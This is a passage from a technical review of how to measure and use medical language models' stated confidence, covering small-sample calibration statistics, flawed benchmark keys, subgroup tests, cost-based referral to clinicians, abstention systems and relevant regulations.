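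The problem gets worse if the same ratings also determine how much to lower the model's confidence. The test result may then improve because confidence falls on the cases rated atypical, even though confidence stays high on the atypical cases that the ratings missed.

### How many atypical cases a test needs

If a model answers $n$ atypical cases and gets a share $p$ right, the 95% margin of error for its accuracy is about

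$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model answers 60% of 50 cases correctly, the margin of error is 13.6 points either way, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With 25 cases, as in the Japanese set, the margin is 19 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so a margin of 5 points requires about 370.

If a tenth of patients have atypical presentations, researchers would have to label about 3,700 cases to find 370 atypical ones. If 30% of the 1,273 MedQA test questions described atypical patients, there would be only about 380, with almost none left for fitting a correction. Kopka and Feufel recommend testing symptom checkers on at least 45 cases, as a practical minimum when entering more by hand isn't feasible. With 45 cases, the margin of error here would be 14 points.

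Other measures also become less precise with fewer questions. Bentegeac and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.10 for GPT-4o's stated confidence on about 2,500 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.11. With 50 similar questions, the interval would be about seven times as wide, roughly 0.03 to 0.17.

Running each of 50 cases ten times reduces the noise from random sampling of answers, but it adds no information about other patients, so the sample is still 50 cases. Writing a typical and an atypical version of each case helps more, because both versions share the same disease and question. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 typical versions right and 60 of the 100 atypical versions. In 25 pairs it gets only the typical version right, and in 5 only the atypical one. The margin of error for the 20-point difference is then 10 points, compared with 12.4 for two unrelated groups of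 100.

### Why ECE is too high in small groups

Because the ECE adds up absolute gaps, a chance excess of right answers in one confidence group can't cancel a chance shortage in another, and both raise the total. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average gap in a group of $n$ answers is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives equally many answers at confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. On 1,000 typical cases, with 200 answers at each level, its ECE averages about 0.024. On 50 atypical cases, with ten at each level, it averages about 0.10. The model's calibration seems four times worse on atypical cases only because there are fewer of them.

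Researchers can test whether calibration is worse on atypical cases by drawing many random sets of 50 typical cases and computing the ECE of each. If the ECE of the atypical cases falls within the usual range for these sets, there is little evidence that their calibration is worse. Researchers can also simulate outcomes from the model's own confidences, so that an answer given at 0.7 is correct in 70% of the simulations. The resulting ECEs show what a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same cases.

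### Measures from clinical risk prediction

Statisticians who test clinical risk scores use measures that suit small groups better. The simplest is calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average predicted risk with the observed rate of the outcome. For a language model, this is average confidence minus accuracy. If a model averages 85% confidence on 50 atypical cases and gets 60% right, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. The margin of error is about 14 points, so the model is clearly overconfident, though the exact amount is uncertain.

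The difference can be positive or negative, so chance errors in opposite directions can cancel, and having few cases in a group does not bias it upwards. Its sign also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

Calibration-in-the-large can miss errors that balance out. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 80% of them, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.55 and is right on 70%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75. The calibration slope can detect these errors. It is the coefficient $\beta$ in a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is right from the log-odds of its stated confidence. The regression is like the earlier test of typicality scores, but without the typicality term.

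The best slope is 1. In the example, the log-odds of the stated confidences are 2.94 and 0.20, and the log-odds of the accuracies are 1.39 and 0.85. The slope is (1.39 − 0.85) / (2.94 − 0.20) = 0.20, so the confidences are much too spread out. A slope above 1 would mean that they are too close together.

The slope is hard to estimate from stated confidence for two reasons. First, a confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to cap it, for instance at 99%, and the choice of cap affects the slope. Second, if a model states nearly the same confidence for every case, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did for children's wrist X-rays, the data provide almost no information about the slope.

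A smoothed calibration curve shows at which confidence levels a model is overconfident or underconfident. Researchers plot each answer's outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) against the model's confidence and fit a flexible curve through the points. Because they don't sort answers into groups, the result doesn't depend on where group boundaries fall. They can also add a band to show the curve's uncertainty, but with 50 cases the band will usually be too wide to show much about the curve's shape. For a group that small, calibration-in-the-large with its margin of error is the most useful figure. A curve makes more sense with several hundred cases.

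### When the answer key is wrong

All these measures treat the answer key as correct. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, checked this assumption for MedQA. OpenAI's o1 model missed 63 of the 1,273 test questions, and the researchers looked up each one in its original question bank. Fourteen lacked a figure needed for the answer, such as a graph of pressure and volume in the heart. Another twelve were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. So 26 of the 63 apparent errors (41%) were on flawed questions.

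The 26 questions are only 2% of the test, but they can make a strong model look overconfident. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and always states 99% confidence. If the key is wrong for 2% of the questions, only about 97% of the model's answers will be marked right, so it will look overconfident by 2 points. Out of 1,000 questions, it will appear to make about 30 confident errors, but about 20 of those will be errors in the key. Recalibrating the model on this test would lower its stated confidence to about 97%, which is below its true accuracy.

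The effect could be much larger among atypical cases, because a question with missing information can look like an atypical presentation. One MedQA question describes a three-month-old with a heart murmur, and the answer is a missing piece of chromosome 22. A later version of the question adds that the baby has muscle spasms during blood pressure measurement, a hallmark of this condition. Someone labelling the original version could reasonably call it atypical because the hallmark is absent. If 5 of 50 cases in an atypical group had faulty keys, the same excellent model would look about 10 points overconfident there.

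Removing the 26 flawed questions would raise o1's accuracy from 95.0% to 97.0%, but this correction is one-sided because Liu and colleagues checked only the questions o1 missed. Some of the 1,210 it got right may be flawed too. A fair audit would have clinicians check every question, or a random sample, without seeing the model's answers.

The audit also shows how choosing cases after seeing the results can bias a comparison between models. Of the 37 sound questions that o1 missed, o3-mini got 49% right, GPT-4.5 41% and DeepSeek-R1 38%. A set of "hard" cases built from these questions would give o1 a score of zero and make it look far worse than the others, even if it were the best model on new cases.

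The models detected few of the flaws. Neither o1 nor o3-mini pointed out a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of the 26 questions, and the newer GPT-5.2 Pro did so in six.

### Written answers and real records

Multiple-choice options help a model by including the right answer, so removing them can change the results. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) measured confidence by the agreement among ten sampled answers. With four options, GPT-5.1 was 89.2% accurate, and its average confidence was 92.7%. When it had to answer in its own words, its accuracy was 69.3% and its confidence 90.2%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 3.5 points to 21, although the comparison is approximate because the two question sets may differ.

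Part of that gap may come from the grading. Another model, GPT-5-mini, graded each written answer against the key, and its grades matched an intensive care doctor's on 89% of the answers they both graded. If every disagreement were a correct answer marked wrong, GPT-5.1's true accuracy would be about 11 points higher and the gap would be half as large. Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that grading against the original key can reject plausible alternatives.

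Physicians often grade written answers on a scale. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) combines 9,217 physician scores from several studies, including some on a 19-point scale for diagnostic reasoning. A stated confidence of 80% has no clear meaning for an answer that earns 14 of 19 points. Researchers have to decide in advance the minimum score that counts as correct and tell the model what its confidence refers to. A stricter cut-off would make the model look more overconfident, even if its stated confidences stayed the same.

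Grading can also show whether a model's confidence rises with the quality of its answers. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, older models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained radiology findings to patients, and the correlation between their stated certainty and accuracy never exceeded 0.124.

The diagnoses in real patient records can also be wrong. *MIMIC-RD* (2026), a test on rare diseases, started with 223 patients whose hospital records mentioned such a disease and kept 145 confirmed cases. Atypical presentations are harder to find because doctors may have missed them. If a doctor recorded a painless heart attack as indigestion, a model that correctly suggests a heart attack gets marked wrong. The atypical cases with a correct diagnosis on record are those that doctors eventually recognised, so they may be easier to diagnose than the rest. Following patients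 for several months would catch some of the missed diagnoses.

A record written after the diagnosis can also reveal the answer. In *CUPCase*, GPT-4o kept 88% of its free-text performance when it received only the first fifth of each case. The opening sections may contain strong hints, or the model may have seen the published reports in training. A realistic test would include only what the clinician knew at the time of the decision.

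### Testing by patient group and language

Testoni and Calixto's main experiment is a useful template for testing subgroups. They took 2,364 MedQA questions about adults and added one sentence to each, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Catholic". Each question is compared with its own original version, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the results. The sentence "The patient identifies as heterosexual" shows how much of the change comes from adding any sentence of this kind. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for five of the nine models.

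| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy, "heterosexual" | Accuracy, "homosexual" | Confidence, "homosexual" | ECE, "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 | −5.5 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.7 | −2.9 | −2.6 | +1.9 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 64.2% | −1.6 | −2.4 | −1.8 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 | −0.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 | 0.0 |

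GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3 points while its confidence barely changed, so its confidence didn't reflect the extra errors. GPT-5.1's confidence fell about as much as its accuracy. Its Brier score rose by 6%, which Testoni and Calixto describe as a significant calibration loss, but its ECE was unchanged, which suggests that the rise came mainly from additional errors. In one of their written-answer examples, GPT-5.1 switched from the correct answer, a kidney complication of cirrhosis, to kidney disease caused by HIV. Its confidence stayed high, although nothing in the case pointed to HIV.

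Religious markers alone had smaller and less consistent effects. Testoni and Calixto write that combining them with "homosexual" often did more harm than the two separate effects added together. In their figures, accuracy fell by more than that sum in 8 of 27 combinations of model and religious marker.

The changes in ECE are easier to interpret than the values, because the confidence measure isn't a probability. To calculate it, the entropy of the ten answers is divided by its maximum, ln 4, and the result is subtracted from 1. If eight answers agree and two choose another option, the entropy is 0.50 and the confidence is 1 − 0.50/1.39 = 0.64. If the majority answer in such cases were right 80% of the time, the measure would make the model look underconfident by 16 points, even though the share of agreeing answers would be perfectly calibrated.

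Researchers can test the effect of language in a similar way, by asking a model the same questions in two languages. Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues machine-translated 4,989 Arabic exam questions into English for *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026). DeepSeek-V3.2 was about equally accurate in both languages (62.4% in Arabic and 62.9% in English). Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 57.6% in English to 42.1% in Arabic, and that of Med42-70B, a model adapted for medicine, fell from 53.2% to 33.6%. Nobody checked the translations by hand, so errors in them may have lowered the English scores and hidden part of the difference.

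Abouzahir and colleagues found a correlation between stated confidence and accuracy of −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English, and concluded that more confident answers were less accurate on average. That follows if they compared answers, or groups of answers, from the same model. If they compared models with each other, the correlation shows only that the more confident models were less accurate, and each model's confidence could still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. They don't specify in the text which comparison they made.

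A correlation also can't show whether calibration is worse in Arabic. Testing that requires comparing each model's average confidence with its accuracy in each language. If Med42-70B stated the same average confidence in both languages, its confidence minus accuracy would be almost 20 points higher in Arabic, and a correction fitted on English questions would not remove that difference.

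## Using confidence to decide when a clinician takes over

A clinic can use a model's confidence to choose between acting on the answer and referring the case, which means withholding the answer and passing the case to a clinician. The choice depends on two costs. Let $R$ be the cost of a clinician's review and $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, acting on it costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Referral is cheaper when

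$$(1-p)\,L > R, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < 1-\frac{R}{L}$$

If one error is as bad as 20 reviews, the clinic should refer every case with a confidence below 0.95. The threshold falls to 0.80 if an error is as bad as 5 reviews and rises to 0.99 if it is as bad as 100. Boie and colleagues likewise conclude that no threshold suits every use, since a stricter one prevents more of the confident errors but also withholds more correct answers.

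The rule fails when the stated confidence is far from the true probability. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.96 for a heart attack patient without chest pain, but its answers for such patients are right only 60% of the time. The clinic calculates the expected loss from acting on the answer as 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 reviews, less than the 1 review needed for a referral, so it lets the answer through. The true expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8 reviews.

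A few atypical patients with overstated confidence can account for most of the harm. Imagine 100 patients, all with a stated confidence of 0.96. The model is right about 98% of the 90 typical patients and 60% of the 10 atypical ones, so its overall accuracy is 94.2% and its calibration looks good. If one error is as bad as 20 reviews, acting on every answer causes expected harm equal to 90 × 0.4 = 36 reviews for the typical patients and 10 × 8 = 80 for the atypical ones. The total of 116 is worse than the 100 reviews needed to check everybody. If the clinic could flag the atypical patients and refer only them, the total would fall to 46. It would be 58 if the flag also caught 20 typical patients by mistake, or 81 if it instead missed half of the atypical patients.

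The rule also assumes that the reviewing clinician is always right. If clinicians err with probability $e$, the expected loss from a referral is $R + eL$, and the threshold becomes $1 - e - R/L$. Clinician error matters most for atypical patients, because they are hard for doctors too. In the stroke experiment described earlier, 35% of physicians misdiagnosed the atypical case. At that rate, the expected loss from a referral would be equivalent to 1 + 0.35 × 20 = 8 reviews, the same as from acting on the answer that is right 60% of the time. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose the optimal treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). Referring hard cases therefore works best when it leads to more than a quick second look, such as a further test or a specialist's opinion.

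### Error rates and the share of cases answered

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among answers above each confidence threshold against coverage, the share of cases those answers make up. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is roughly flat, and referring more cases to clinicians doesn't make the remaining answers more accurate. If a model is 80% accurate and gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one, the error rate stays at zero until coverage passes 80%.

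Two perfectly calibrated models can have very different curves. Suppose each answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Model A assigns every answer a confidence of 0.80. Model B assigns 0.98 to 50 answers, 49 of which are right, and 0.62 to the other 50, 31 of which are right. With a threshold of 0.95, the clinic refers all 100 of Model A's cases but only 50 of Model B's, and it misses one error among Model B's other 50. If an error counts as much as 20 reviews, the totals are 100 for Model A and 70 for Model B. Model B needs fewer reviews because its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.5 for Model A.

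Discrimination alone isn't enough either. If Model B's confidence scores were 0.99 and 0.96 instead of 0.98 and 0.62, its AUROC would be unchanged, but every answer would pass the threshold and the 20 errors would count as much as 400 reviews. Recalibration could fix this for Model B but couldn't help Model A.

Current models are closer to Model B, but even with its level of discrimination, reaching a low error rate means withholding many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. It estimates that lowering a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding answers would mean discarding more than half of its correct ones.

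Stated confidence also makes a threshold hard to adjust finely, because models tend to state multiples of 5%. Many answers can share a confidence of exactly 95%, and raising the threshold from 95% to 96% would then refer all of them to a clinician at once.

### Systems that abstain or refer

In *EVADE*, Raiaan and Fahad (2026) built a system that can decline to answer questions about medical images. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, without retraining it. The model first answers from the whole image, and the system combines the model's stated confidence with the probability of its answer tokens. If this combined confidence is high enough, the system gives the answer. Otherwise, the model picks the region it considers most relevant and answers again from an enlarged view of it. If the two answers agree and the higher of their confidences passes a second threshold, the system gives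 that answer. If they disagree, the model answers once more using both views, and the system abstains if confidence is still too low.

The table compares EVADE with a simpler system that abstains whenever the model's initial confidence is low. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, excluding abstentions.

| Test set | Accuracy, no abstention | Simple threshold: answered | Accuracy | EVADE: answered | Accuracy |
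|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 74.1% | 78.5% | 71.6% | 96.8% | 72.0% |
| SLAKE | 70.7% | 46.4% | 59.6% | 84.9% | 66.9% |
| PathVQA | 63.9% | 55.7% | 68.0% | 70.5% | 68.9% |

The SLAKE result shows that a threshold can fail badly when confidence poorly separates right answers from wrong ones. The simple system withheld more than half of its answers, and about 80% of the withheld answers were right, compared with 60% of the answers it gave. A clinician reviewing the withheld answers would have spent most of the time on ones that were already correct.

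EVADE improved accuracy only on PathVQA. About half of the answers it withheld there would have been right, assuming it seldom changed the model's original answer. It would still get 31.1% of the remaining cases wrong, which is too many for the clinic in the example. Each answer would carry an average burden equal to 6.2 reviews, so the clinic would do better to refer every case.

EVADE lowered the ECE on all three sets, by 23% to 45%. The enlarged view contributed little, because enlarging a random region worked about as well as enlarging the one the model chose. Raiaan and Fahad attribute the gains mainly to checking whether the two answers agree. They also tested a version in which the model checked its own answer. On VQA-RAD and SLAKE, this version ranked answers better than EVADE did, but its ECEs were 0.519 and 0.456, so a clinic would have to recalibrate it before applying the cost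 rule.

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tested referral on a narrower task. Their model read spinal MRI reports and judged whether each of three kinds of narrowing was present at each of six levels of the lower spine. They measured confidence as $2|p-0.5|$, twice the distance from one half of the model's probability $p$ that narrowing was present. A probability of 0.60 gives a confidence of 0.20, and one of 0.05 gives 0.90, because it is a fairly confident prediction that there is no narrowing.

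A classifier that read the hidden states of a 13-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, compared with 0.27 for the probability the model stated. The classifier was also better for choosing which cases to refer. Averaged over all possible referral rates, accuracy on the remaining cases was 99.7% with the classifier and 98.8% with the stated probability. These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because about 95% of the labels were negative and a program that always answered "no narrowing" would be right about 95% of the time. The many easy negatives also lower the ECE. On a version that gives more weight to the less common probabilities, the classifier's error was 0.08 and the stated probability's was 0.23.

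Strong and colleagues then gave the 30 least certain cases, about 5% of the test set, to 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists. Participants who disagreed with the model saw its main reasons for and against the diagnosis and could change their answers. Every participant became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. They also made the right choice about switching more often than they would have if they had chosen without regard to whether the model was correct. But the study had no comparison group that only got a second look at the report, and finding a diagnosis in a report is easier than making one from a patient's symptoms.

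### How people respond to a model's doubts

A system can show an uncertain answer with a warning instead of withholding it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 members of the public, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For some participants, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

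Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 74.2% for people who had no AI and mostly searched the internet. First-person warnings raised accuracy to 72.8%. Accuracy was 67.9% with impersonal warnings such as "It's not clear, but", an increase that could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues assigned the warnings at random, so the warnings did not indicate which answers were wrong. They helped by making people more cautious towards a system that was wrong half the time. This caution may have extended to answers without a warning. When the AI was wrong and gave no warning, participants who saw first-person warnings on other answers answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for those who never saw a warning. With a more accurate AI, random warnings could do more harm than good by leading people to reject correct answers.

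*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied warnings that depended on the model's confidence. The 301 participants, also members of the public, read a model's explanations of its answers to general knowledge questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the model's token probabilities. The explanations therefore left out much of the information in those probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising errors.

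When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the trials in which the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their final answers were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A clinician may be able to make better use of a warning that the model is unsure.

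Words are also an imprecise way to express confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, and on answers introduced by "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time. A hospital that wants staff to apply a threshold of 0.95 would do better to show them a number or apply the threshold automatically.

### Clinicians who see the model's answer

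Recent studies with clinicians have mostly tested AI advice without a stated confidence, but their results help in deciding whether a reviewer should see the model's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with a model's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

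The sources influenced physicians even when the model was wrong. When physicians had answered correctly and the model had not, they kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that one did. The study did not assign supportive sources at random, so some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because they already found the model's answer convincing. Still, a plausible citation could lead a physician to accept a wrong answer, just as an unwarranted confidence score of 96% could.

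Overall, physicians switched to the model's correct answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and gave up their own correct answer in 35.4% of the cases where the model was wrong. Suppose a reviewer with the same habits is right 70% of the time, whether or not the model is right. Showing the model's answer then helps on average only if the model is right more than about 56% of the time:

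$$0.3 \times 0.643\,q > 0.7 \times 0.354\,(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > 0.56$$

where $q$ is the model's accuracy on the referred cases. Referral selects cases in which the model is likely to be wrong, so $q$ may well be below this level. A clinic could ask the reviewer to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, which would at least reveal how often the answer changes the reviewer's mind.

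Other studies support this caution. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians became significantly more confident with AI help but not significantly more accurate. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians trusted 23.9% of one system's wrong outputs and 27.4% of another's. The study counted an output as trusted if a physician ranked it first among three, so these figures don't show how many physicians would have acted on it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes mixed evidence on whether language models improve physicians' performance.

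### The cost of too many referrals

A system can avoid nearly all confident errors by referring nearly every case to a clinician, but then it saves almost no work. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model predicted which patients would lose blood supply to part of the brain after a burst aneurysm. It assigned a low risk to patients who later had this complication less often than intensive care specialists did, but it also assigned a low risk less often to patients who did not. The paper attributes the model's apparent advantage to a more cautious threshold rather than a better ability to tell the two groups apart.

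An underconfident model can also cause unnecessary referrals. GPT-5.5 got all of Nazzal's memory cases right, but its average confidence was below 80%, so a clinic that refers cases with confidence below 95% would probably refer most of them.

The cost $R$ also rises with the number of referrals. The first few reviews of the day may take ten minutes each, but a long queue delays treatment for patients who need it, and reviewers who keep finding correct answers may start to approve answers without much thought. If clinicians can review only 20 cases a day, the clinic should choose the 20 with the highest expected cost of error, $(1-p)L$. A case with a confidence of 0.90 and an error cost of 50 then comes before one with a confidence of 0.70 and an error cost of 10, because its expected cost is 5 rather than 3. This ranking requires calibrated probabilities, since ranking by lowest confidence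 alone would put the second case first.

### Checking the model on local patients

A hospital can find out whether a threshold suits its patients by running the model silently. It stores the model's answers and confidences on real cases but doesn't show them to clinicians, who treat patients as usual. Once the diagnoses are settled, the hospital compares them with the stored answers, both overall and for atypical presentations. It can then draw a local risk-coverage curve and count how many cases a day would go to a clinician at each threshold. Silent running also exposes problems that exam questions can't, such as local abbreviations or missing test results.

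If confidence is too high overall, the hospital can recalibrate it on these cases. Suppose the model stated 0.90 for every answer and was right 80% of the time. The log-odds are 2.20 for 0.90 and 1.39 for 0.80, so the simplest correction subtracts 0.81 from the log-odds of every later confidence. A stated confidence of 0.96 becomes 0.91, below the threshold of 0.95. The atypical heart attack patient now gets a referral, but so does every typical patient with the same stated confidence.

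Monitoring gets harder once the system is in use, because clinicians examine the referred cases but nobody routinely checks the answers that pass the threshold, which include the confident errors. The hospital therefore needs to audit a random sample of those answers. For example, it could check 100 a month and investigate if it finds eight or more errors. If the true error rate is 4%, this causes a false alarm in about one month in 20. If the rate rises to 10%, the audit detects it in about four months out of five. A rise confined to atypical patients would barely affect the total, so the hospital should audit a larger share of the answers about them.

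Boie and colleagues warn that a model's calibration may drift and recommend regular re-evaluation. A new version needs testing even if it is more accurate, because calibration can get worse between versions, as it did from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 in *ConfidenceBench*. A hospital can stay on a fixed version, if the provider allows it, and run the new one silently on the same patients before switching. It should also repeat the test after any change to the prompt.

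### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. Such a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and its instructions must give the accuracy measures and describe known circumstances that could affect them. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for the specific groups it will be used on. The Act requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to relying on it too much, and override it.

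These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The United States exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must be for health professionals, must not analyse medical images, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The exemption therefore depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning, but the dermatology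 study shows that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

TRIPOD-LLM (Gallifant et al., 2025) is a guideline for reporting studies of language models in health care. Researchers who follow its checklist report how they measured performance and what part humans played in the evaluation. The guideline does not set a minimum performance for clinical use.

None of the three explicitly requires evidence of calibration by subgroup. The AI Act's wording on groups comes closest, but a manufacturer could plausibly satisfy it by reporting accuracy by age and sex. Those figures would not show how well the system handles atypical presentations.
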